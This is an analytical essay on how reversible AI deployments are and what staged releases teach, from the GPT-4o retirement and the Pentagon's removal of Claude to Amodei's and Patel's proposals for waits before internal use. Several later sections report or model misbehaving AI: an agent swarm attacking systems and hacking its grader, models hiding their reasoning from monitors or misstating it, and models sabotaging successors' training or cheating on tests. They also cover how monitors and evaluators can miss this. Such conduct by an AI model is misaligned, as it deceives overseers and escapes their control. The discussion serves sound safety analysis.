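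A few users have tried to keep GPT-4o available permanently. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some built their own substitutes through the API before the model was retired. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (量子位, 2026) reports that a supporter proposed in October 2026 that OpenAI publish the weights. If OpenAI did so, nobody could withdraw the model afterwards, including OpenAI.

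### Work that relies on AI

Surveys of how many organisations use AI provide little information about how much they depend on it, and interruptions in access provide more. For example, the two-thirds of larger French companies that use generative AI may include some that would hardly miss it and others that would have to stop work without it.

Italy's four-week ban on ChatGPT let economists study what happens when a release is withdrawn. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) compared programmers in Italy with those in France and Portugal, 88,022 in total. During the ban, the Italians' output fell by 6.4% and their use of new programming languages by 8.4%. A 2024 paper by David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared only the four days before and after the ban began and found no significant overall effect. ChatGPT was only four months old at the time, so the ban is weak evidence of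 how much people depend on it today.

*AIDA* (2026) examines more recent interruptions in the market for automated cryptocurrency trading on the Ethereum network. During outages at OpenAI, traders created 32% fewer new trading programs, with a plausible range of 6% to 52%. Existing programs traded as usual during outages at AI companies. These traders rely on AI more to build programs than to run them. Some of the new programs may only have been delayed, because releases rebounded on the third day of a disruption.

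For the small diary study *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten frequent users in South Korea to go without language models for four working days. The participants put off some tasks and dropped others, and one said she would not have taken part if she had had a coding assignment due. But some got better help from other people than they usually got from AI, and some felt the work was more their own. The researchers had chosen people who depended on these tools, and everyone knew when they would get them back. If the removal were permanent, it would be harder to cope by postponing work, but people would also have a reason to relearn what they had stopped doing.

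New York City's schools blocked ChatGPT on their devices and networks in January 2023 and dropped the ban in May. Pupils could still use it on their phones during the ban, so the schools gave up supervision without stopping much use.

The Pentagon has gone furthest in removing a system that people relied on. In March 2026, it declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and set a six-month deadline to stop using Claude, after the company refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Air Force Times (2026) reported that staff resisted. Some delayed because they expected the dispute to end, and some went back to searching large datasets with Excel. Maven, a system for intelligence analysis and targeting, had to be partly rebuilt. One contractor thought certifying a replacement could take 12 to 18 months.

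Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved off Anthropic by 10 September and that Maven had switched months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, according to 정 (2026, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*). Shyam Sankar of Palantir, which supplies Maven, said the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Michael and Sankar both had reasons to make the change sound easy. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* had predicted that swapping the model would take minutes but that retraining the people who relied on it would take much longer.

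So even a large and reluctant organisation can drop a model it relies on within about seven months. But the Pentagon replaced Claude with models from OpenAI, Google and xAI rather than going back to working without AI. If the fault had been one that all language models share, switching to another model would not have fixed it.

### Rivals that have already responded

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within weeks, *The New York Times* reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, and Microsoft added one to its search engine Bing the next day. Anthropic opened Claude to customers on 14 March, and the Chinese company Baidu presented Ernie Bot two days later.

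The timing suggests that ChatGPT led its rivals to release chatbots sooner, but they might have released them eventually without it. Google had shown a conversational model, LaMDA, in 2021. Meta had released a public demo of Galactica, a language model for scientists, two weeks before ChatGPT came out, but withdrew it after three days of criticism. ChatGPT may have brought the competing chatbots forward by months or years.

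Either way, withdrawing ChatGPT in the spring of 2023 would not have undone the response to it. OpenAI's rivals had products to sell and would have welcomed its users. Competition makes the technology as a whole harder to withdraw but any one model easier to withdraw, as the Pentagon discovered. A regulator that wants to withdraw a whole class of systems has to act on all their developers at once.

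### An industry that can resist new rules

Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, agrees with Gans that society learns about AI's effects mostly by using it. But that use also makes the industry bigger, which gives it more political power. By the time a government knows which rules it needs, it may no longer be able to pass them. Callander's example is the cryptocurrency industry, which became the largest political contributor in the 2024 American elections.

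This changes the result of Gans's model, where the planner's ability to withdraw AI is fixed. The following calculation, which is not in either work, uses the earlier example with a 30% chance of harm. Suppose that a government adopts AI in a share *x* of the economy and discovers that it is harmful. The industry then blocks its withdrawal with probability *kx*, where *k* measures how well the industry turns size into power. If good news would lead to full adoption in the second period, the plan is worth

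−0.18 + 0.61*x* − 0.81*kx*³

The last term is the expected damage from harmful systems that the industry keeps in place. If the industry has no political power (*k* = 0), full adoption is best and is worth 0.43. If *k* is 0.5, the best level of adoption is about 71%, worth 0.11. If *k* is 1, the best level is about half, worth 0.02. A government that expects to lose control as the industry grows should start smaller, even if it learns less.

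The size of *k* for AI is uncertain. The industry is trying to gain influence. In August 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of a new political fund with more than $100 million. But in July, the US Senate had voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposal that much of the industry wanted, which would have restricted state AI laws for ten years. In September, California passed its law on frontier models. In 2026, the federal government forced Anthropic to suspend two models that were already public. None of these actions removed a profitable technology from the whole economy, which would be the real test of Callander's argument.

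Callander suggests giving authority over AI to an independent agency before the industry grows, or preventing the companies with the most money from also employing the most people and having the most public sympathy. A divided industry is easier to regulate. When the Pentagon removed Anthropic, for example, its rivals supplied replacements.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee its effects well enough to know what changes to make. By the time the effects are clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is a British royal commission of the early 1900s that thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads.

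Collingridge recommended choosing technologies whose mistakes are quick to discover and easy to correct, rather than trying harder to forecast. His advice supports releasing a model gradually through the developer's own servers, but not publishing its weights.

Nuclear power is a good example of the dilemma. Robin Cowan's *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990) traces how the light-water reactor, which uses ordinary water to cool the core, came to dominate. The US Navy chose it for submarines in the early 1950s, largely because it was compact and the Navy wanted a reactor soon. When the government wanted a civilian power station quickly, the Navy's design was the furthest along in development, and the first large American station, which opened at Shippingport in 1957, used a light-water reactor. In the 1960s, General Electric and Westinghouse sold complete plants at fixed prices and lost money on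 them to win the market. Each new plant added experience that competing designs lacked.

American utilities ordered about 50 reactors in 1966 and 1967. In the same years, advisers to the regulator began to worry that the core of a large reactor could melt and break through its containment building. By then it was much easier to add emergency cooling systems than to start again with a different design. Cowan argues that other designs might have turned out better with the same investment, but nobody can be sure because no other design received it.

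The early lead locked in one reactor design in most countries, but not all. Canada built a successful industry around reactors cooled with heavy water, and Britain kept building gas-cooled ones for decades. Countries could also still give up nuclear power altogether, as Italy did by 1990 and Germany did in 2023.

Callander thinks politics could have the same effect on AI. The first companies to gain influence can lobby for standards that suit their own approach, so later companies copy it instead of trying something else. But companies routinely replace one model with another. GPT-4o lasted 641 days in ChatGPT, while reactors run for 40 years or more. The methods and chips that most models share are a closer parallel to the reactor design.

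Governments did withdraw CFCs, the chemicals sold under names such as Freon. Companies began using them in refrigerators around 1930 and later in spray cans. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. Rich countries ended nearly all production by 1996, and the rest of the world did so by 2010.

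The dilemma was real here, since the harm was invisible for more than 40 years, but it could be solved. A few large companies made most of the CFCs, and they could sell the substitutes. Repairing the damage is taking much longer than ending the use of CFCs did. A 2022 United Nations assessment projected that the ozone layer over Antarctica would recover around 2066, 92 years after the warning. For AI, the case suggests that governments can withdraw even a profitable, widespread product if there is a good replacement. It is much weaker evidence that they can withdraw products that people can copy at home.

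### Options that waiting closes

Waiting also has irreversible effects. As MichaelA points out, it delays the benefits of a good action, and the action may no longer be possible later.

A careful developer may lose its lead to a less careful one. Anthropic kept its first version of Claude for research in 2022, and OpenAI then won the public's attention with ChatGPT. Anthropic lost an early market but kept its place in the industry, and Claude later became the first AI model approved for the Pentagon's classified networks. Anthropic then lost that position, which is better evidence that a careful developer can be displaced, although the dispute was about limits on use rather than delay. The Pentagon still got AI from suppliers that accepted its terms. A developer's restraint can therefore change who supplies a system without changing what the customer does with it.

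Capability may also build up in models that a developer doesn't release, then reach the public in one jump. Suppose that models become twice as capable every six months by some measure. A developer that releases each model exposes the public to one doubling at a time. If it stops releasing for two years but keeps training, its next release is 16 times as capable as the last.

Something like this happened on a small scale with GPT-4. OpenAI finished training it in August 2022 and spent the following months testing it and making it safer. The company released ChatGPT in the meantime, so the public got two generations of models in three and a half months. No disaster followed, which is mild evidence that society can absorb a jump of that size. The argument also applies only if development continues during the delay. If training stopped too, chips and methods could still improve, but nobody has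 tested how large the resulting jump would be, because the leading laboratories did not adopt the pause proposed in 2023.

People can also move their use out of sight, where neither the developer nor the government learns from it. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, found that Italy's ban led to a significant rise in the use of tools for bypassing internet restrictions. A Pentagon official told Vincent about using a private Claude account at home to do in 20 minutes what would take four hours on government systems.

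These examples show that some people evade restrictions, but not that most do. Bonabi and colleagues checked whether Italian programmers had switched to other models or disguised their location, and concluded that this was unlikely to have affected their results much. The programmers' output fell, which should not have happened if most of them had kept using ChatGPT in secret. A ban can therefore reduce use considerably among ordinary users. The evidence is less reassuring about the determined minority, who may include the people a government most wants to watch.

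### Reversal and learning by type of release

The releases that teach most about daily life tend to be harder to undo, although open weights are an exception.

| Type of release | How hard it is to undo | What it can teach |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Easy, unless the model has already helped to build its successor | How the model behaves in real work, among the developer's own staff |
| Selected customers, as with GPT-3 in 2020 | Easy at first, but a matter of months once a customer has built it into important systems | What customers do with the model and how some misuse it, but little about rare harms |
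| Public access for a few days, as with the April 2025 update | Easy, since OpenAI restored the old version in about a day | Common, visible faults, and rare ones if someone is looking for them |
| Public access for a year or more, as with GPT-4o | Technically easy, but users may protest, and rivals' products remain | Slow effects on people and work, if there is still a comparison group |
| Weights in stages, as with GPT-2 | Impossible for the sizes already published, though the developer can withhold the next | What outside researchers find in a smaller model before a larger one appears |
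| Weights of the strongest model at once | Impossible once copies have spread | How the model works inside and how people can modify it, but little about who uses it and for what |

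## Whether lessons from weaker systems hold for stronger ones

A developer that releases one system to learn how to build the next assumes that the lessons will carry over and that people will survive the failures behind those lessons. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubt the first assumption and reject the second for any AI that could overpower humanity.

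### One try at the system that counts

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares divide AI development into "Before", when an AI cannot kill everyone or resist people who want to change its goals, and "After", when it would succeed if it tried. They argue that researchers can safely test alignment methods (ways to make an AI reliably do what people intend) only on systems from Before, but the methods then have to work the first time on a system from After.

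A method that works on a weaker AI may fail on a stronger one because the AI's situation has changed. A commenter on Boaz Barak's *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) reprinted the book's online supplement, which imagines testing a co-worker called Bob as mock dictator of a town before making him dictator of a country. Bob knows that the townspeople can still throw him out, so his good behaviour is weak evidence of what he would do with an army.

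Researchers could try to trick an AI into believing it had real power. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that researchers would need a theory of how the AI thinks to tell whether the trick had worked, and that nobody can test such a theory in the conditions that matter. Earlier AIs may also have built the dangerous AI, which could then think differently from any system people have studied.

Yudkowsky returned to the argument in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), using space probes as examples. NASA had flown earlier probes, knew the physics and could test equipment in vacuum chambers, but it lost the Mars Observer three days before the probe was due to enter orbit. The likely cause was fuel vapour that had leaked past a valve during eleven months in zero gravity, conditions that no test on Earth had reproduced. Engineers had designed an earlier lander, Viking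 1, to accept software updates from Earth so that they could fix mistakes. In 1982 an update meant to protect its battery overwrote the software that pointed its antenna, and they never regained contact.

These cases show that experience and a plan for corrections can both fall short, but they don't show how often either would fall short with AI. NASA built the Mars Observer for a single new mission, while AI companies release similar models every few months. And Viking 1 had worked for six years before the update that ended its mission.

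Several alignment researchers think people will learn a lot from those similar models. The discussion of *Irretrievability* quotes Paul Christiano, who expects researchers to learn much from trial and error before the critical point, and Sam Marks, who suggests that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it. Yudkowsky accepts that people can learn from early failures but doubts that they will learn enough.

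Barak objects that there will be many generations of Bob. One will do an intern's work, a later one will manage a team, and another might in effect run a town. For the book's story to come true, each would have to hide its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. Barak expects visible failures of growing size, so that if a catastrophe does come, people will have "had many shots and missed them all".

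Weaker AIs may try to cause harm and fail before stronger ones can succeed, which is a good objection to the idea that disaster would come without any warning. The objection is weaker for an AI that can tell it would lose, which has a reason to behave well until it expects to win. Developers may also learn the wrong lesson from the failures they see. Training a model until it stops visibly cheating may make it honest or only better at hiding its cheating, and developers could see either result as progress.

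Lessons from weaker systems may not hold for stronger ones even if progress is continuous, as OpenAI expects, because gradual gains in capability can still reach a point at which a safeguard fails.

### Power that people hand over slowly

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) expect society to have many tries. They compare AI with electricity and the internet. Researchers invent new methods, companies turn them into products, and people and organisations adopt the products. Each stage has its own speed limit, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect the largest effects on the economy and society to take decades, with people remaining in control throughout. More and more human work would consist of supervising AI.

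Their main recommendation for catastrophic risks is resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover from it. Experience can build resilience. For example, a bank that has handled a hundred small frauds involving AI has trained staff and working procedures when a large one comes. They also want policies that reduce uncertainty about AI, and they warn that drastic measures against a hypothetical superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

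Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares about where an AI's power comes from. Narayanan and Kapoor think it comes mostly from the people who adopt the system, who can adopt it slowly and can stop. Yudkowsky and Soares think a sufficiently intelligent system can take power that nobody has given it. Christiano, who holds a similar view, explains in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026) why people might have very little chance of controlling even a system trained entirely inside a data centre.

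The evidence up to late 2026 partly supports both sides. No AI has yet automated white-collar jobs from end to end, which fits a slow spread through the economy. But AI companies have adopted their own models quickly. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) reports that by mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every human workday. In November, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026).

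A company can use a model to build a better one without waiting for hospitals and law firms to adopt the first. Slow adoption elsewhere therefore gives little protection against fast progress inside a few companies. That progress does not prove that the resulting systems could overpower anyone, but it leaves less time to find out whether they could.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe their forecast as the median outcome, not a certainty. Someone could accept the forecast and still worry about a 5% chance of an unrecoverable disaster.

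### When the lesson arrives with the catastrophe

Suppose a developer plans to release two equally powerful systems, one after the other, using the same safety method. There is a 10% chance that the method is flawed. Each system is worth 10 to society if the method works and does 40 in damage if it is flawed.

The first release is worth 5 on average (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40). The second is also worth 5 if the developer ignores the first result, but 9 (0.9 × 10) if the developer cancels it when the first fails, so the lesson adds 4.

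Now suppose that a failure does 1,000 in damage and leaves nobody to make another decision. The two releases together have an expected value of −82 (0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 1,000), whether or not the developer planned to learn from the first. Planning to learn adds no value because only a failure would persuade the developer to cancel the second release, and after a failure nobody is left to cancel it.

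Starting with a weaker system helps if it reveals the flaw while the damage is still limited. Let *w* be the chance that it does. If the developer builds the strong system only when no warning appears, the strong system is worth

9 − 100(1 − *w*)

| Chance that the weak system reveals a flaw | Value of then building the strong system if no warning appears |
|---|---|
| 0% | −91 |
| 50% | −41 |
| 90% | −1 |
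| 95% | 4 |
| 99% | 8 |

A careful developer should build the strong system after a clean trial only if the weak one had at least a 91% chance of exposing the flaw. A developer that would build it unless it saw a warning still benefits from a better trial, because each extra percentage point in that chance reduces its expected loss by 1.

Barak would put *w* high, since he expects bad tendencies to become visible well before they become catastrophic. Yudkowsky and Soares would put it low for any flaw that an AI has a reason to hide. Narayanan and Kapoor would dispute the worst loss of 1,000. If it were 80, the strong system would be worth 1 on average even if the weak one could reveal nothing.

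The calculation includes only one dangerous step, but there may be many such steps. If ten successive systems could each do irreparable damage, and the safety method has a 99% chance of working on each, the chance of at least one failure is about 10%.

### A wait before a model helps build the next

In the autumn of 2026, debate shifted to how AI companies use unreleased models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement.

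An incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing site Hugging Face also alarmed Amodei. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the software that graded their work. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei feared that an equally misaligned swarm with greater abilities could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. The incident is the kind of visible failure that Barak predicts. It is also an example of learning without a public release, because unreleased models caused it.

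Amodei thinks that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. The models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying their alignment would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. He thinks current models offer a great deal of insight. If he is right, developers learned something about misuse and flattery from the early chatbots but little about how to control a powerful agent. In that case, even if mistakes do the least harm while systems are weak, developers may also learn the least from them.

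In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei outlined possible legislation that would impose a waiting period before a much more capable model could be used to help improve future frontier models. The wait might be 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could lengthen it. Amodei calls this a speed limit, but it sets a length of time, while the limits that Koh and Sanguanmoo studied cap how far a technology may go.

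Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait itself. The Straits Times reports that it also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates the median delays that the waits would cause in reaching two milestones. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the delay to superintelligence.

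| Wait before a model can help with AI research | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

The delays can exceed a single wait because each new generation has to wait. They are still short because researchers keep working during each wait with the best model they have, which is only slightly worse. In September Amodei had hoped that slowing down might provide an extra year or two, and 126 days is about a third of a year. The two analyses agree partly because both rely on modelling by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group Lifland writes for. Lifland supports the wait but wants a longer one, and would rather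 pause AI research now and negotiate a slowdown with China.

Waiting also produces information only if somebody uses the time to look for problems. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a rule that reserves the time for this. The developer would send an auditor a digital fingerprint of the model's exact weights, then use the model only for safety testing for a fixed period, which might start at 10 days and grow to 90. The period would have to grow because some problems, such as those involving swarms, long tasks or memory, take longer to surface in more capable models.

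### Too dangerous to release

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios a few days before Amodei's second essay, describes debates inside the two companies. More than two dozen sources described unreleased models so powerful that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. The sources said that the models were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that some of the most advanced hid their reasoning or wrote a false account of it for the people monitoring them.

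The companies and outside researchers were debating whether to stop releasing their strongest models and keep them for internal use. Some insiders wanted to stop training new ones. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

The sources are anonymous, and Mills does not say what share of employees agree with them. Worried people may also be more willing to talk to a reporter. But the accounts come from two rival companies, and Anthropic did not dismiss the concern in its reply. If the sources are right, the best models may increasingly work out of public view.

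### Patel's condition of public use

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks this would be the worst available choice. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2 December 2026), he supports Amodei's wait but adds the condition that no model may help build its successor until the public has used it for at least 90 days.

1. **Building a successor is the most dangerous use of a model.** A model that wanted to could poison the next one's training data or leave gaps in the security around it. The next model could then do everything people feared from the first, and more.
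2. **Public release requires only some of the same protections.** If a company's monitors cannot catch a model that is helping someone make a biological weapon, nobody should trust them to catch a swarm of agents that is sabotaging the next model.
3. **A model that is too dangerous for the public is therefore too dangerous to build its successor.** Patel compares a company that disagrees to someone who thinks their pit bull is too dangerous for the park and leaves it at home with the baby.
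4. **Without a rule, companies will keep their best models inside.** A release takes work that slows down research, and a model that replaces workers may provoke the public or the government. Meanwhile, income from users matters less to a company than reaching superintelligence first.
5. **The rule should make internal progress depend on public use.** Patel expects this to help developers improve alignment, alert the public and governments to what AI can do, keep one company from gaining too much power and slow the race between companies.

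Patel does not want companies to release models as soon as they finish training. They could first add safeguards, and the public version could refuse advanced AI research so that foreign rivals could not use it to catch up. For example, Anthropic could use Claude Mythos for its own AI research only after Claude Fable, the more heavily safeguarded version, had been available to the public.

Some evidence supports the fourth step. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Patel cites a leaked investor letter. According to the letter, Anthropic's own use makes up roughly a third of all use of Claude, up from less than 10% in the first half of the year. The investor also estimates that more than 70% of Anthropic's computing power goes to training, experiments and the company's own use of Claude. Liberty reports that Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's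 coding product Codex, called the model Astra "probably our biggest competitive advantage" before its general release and said it had let his team bring some plans forward by six months. Sottiaux has a product to promote and the investor's estimate may be wrong, but both accounts suggest that a company can gain a lot from keeping a model to itself for a while.

### Two ways for a model to be dangerous

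The second step is the weakest, because public release and internal use require overlapping protections, but each requires some that the other does not. A model that reliably follows instructions may be safe with a hundred vetted engineers yet too dangerous for the public, because some users would ask it for help making a weapon.

Patel's comparison with the dog works better for a model that is dangerous because of what it does unprompted. If a company suspects that a model is deceiving the company's staff, keeping outsiders from using it does not remove the danger. The employees who spoke to Axios described this problem, so Patel's conclusion applies to the models they fear most, though not to every model that a company withholds.

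Whether internal use is riskier overall depends on how much of the work people still check. Amodei says AI cannot yet build its successor without human intervention and understanding. If a model writes short pieces of code that engineers read, a company may run less risk by using it internally than by offering it to millions of strangers. If the model designs experiments, changes the training data and reviews its own work, a flaw could pass into its successor before anyone noticed. The risk then grows with each generation, while a criminal who misuses the public version can do only what that version is capable of.

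Even if internal use is riskier, that alone does not justify a release. Under Patel's rule, a company that goes ahead releases the system publicly and then uses it internally, so society bears both risks. The public period has to reduce the risk of internal use enough, or bring enough other benefits, to outweigh the harm it causes.

The rule could also encourage bad releases. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September, and a company that withholds a model today can still use it in its research. Under Patel's rule, the company couldn't use that model to help develop the next one, so a company behind its rivals might persuade itself that its safeguards were good enough. The rule would be safer if someone outside the company had to approve the release.

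### What a quiet 90 days would prove

Yedidia finds most of Patel's argument convincing and calls the condition a big improvement on Amodei's proposal, although he would prefer to stop frontier progress altogether. He is less convinced that a trouble-free period of public release would be strong evidence that a model can safely build its successor.

A calculation supports his doubt. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model would sabotage its successor if it had the opportunity, and that a safe model would cause no trouble in public. If a saboteur has a 50% chance of causing visible trouble among ordinary users, a period without such trouble lowers the probability that the model is a saboteur from 5% to 2.6%. If a saboteur's chance of causing visible trouble is only 10%, the probability falls to 4.5%, and the public has learned almost nothing about the danger the rule is meant to address.

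That chance is probably higher for careless behaviour than for deliberate sabotage. A model that cheats on a customer's software tests may well cheat on a researcher's experiments, and one that ignores a customer's restrictions may also ignore a laboratory's. Millions of users would give these habits many chances to appear, including in situations that a test team might not think of. If Barak is right that bad tendencies grow gradually and show up across many tasks, a period of public use would reveal a good share of them.

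Deliberate sabotage is different because the model's opportunities for it differ between settings. A user who asks for a holiday itinerary, for example, gives the model no way to alter its successor. OpenAI's researchers found that GPT-5.2 could usually tell tests from real conversations, and a capable model should be able to tell a customer's request from work on its developer's own training code at least as easily.

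Patel's proposed safeguard makes this worse. At 100 million uses a day, 90 days without a failure would rule out a failure rate above about one in three billion for failures that could occur in any use. But if the public version refuses to do advanced AI research, none of those uses involves the work that the safeguard is meant to make safe. If it didn't refuse, some users would try such research, though few have the computing power to train a frontier model.

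Some failures would also take longer than 90 days to appear. If a model hides a flaw in training data, people may not see the effect until somebody has trained the next model and deployed it. By then the public period is over, and the company has already done what the rule was supposed to delay.

### What release adds to outside evaluators

Amodei's September plan proposes another way for outsiders to learn about internal models. Each frontier company would give a team from an independent organisation such as METR the same sort of access that its employees have. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and Lifland supports making them compulsory.

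| | Public users | Embedded evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| What they can observe | The released version, in an enormous variety of tasks | The internal version, its records and the training of its successor |
| What they are likely to find | Common faults, ways around the safeguards and some rare failures | Weak controls, unexplained changes and misbehaviour during AI research |
| What they are likely to miss | Anything that happens only inside the company | Rare failures in ordinary use, and whatever they do not think to look for |
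| Whom they can tell | Anyone | Whoever their agreement with the company allows |

Evaluators are much better placed than users to learn whether a model would sabotage its successor, because they can watch it do the relevant work. They could ask the company to let a new model conduct a small research project on a copy of the company's systems, then inspect every change before anything reached the real successor. This would test the model in the relevant conditions without exposing the public to it. It would still not answer Yudkowsky and Soares, since a model that recognised the copy might wait until it was working on the real systems.

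The volume of records also makes rare sabotage hard for evaluators to find. If one task in 100,000 contains sabotage, a team that reads 1,000 randomly chosen records has about a 1% chance of finding a case. Other AI models can search far more records, but they may share the blind spots of the model they are checking. Anthropic's first search for security incidents missed one of four incidents.

After a public release, thousands of security researchers, journalists and hostile users would try to break the model's safeguards, and they could describe what happened without the company's permission. Governments would also learn more about what the companies' best models can do, although a heavily restricted public version might hide some of the abilities that matter most.

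Users can complain and evaluators can report a problem, but neither can force the company to delay the next model. Amodei therefore proposes that the government should be able to block a model's internal use as well as its release.
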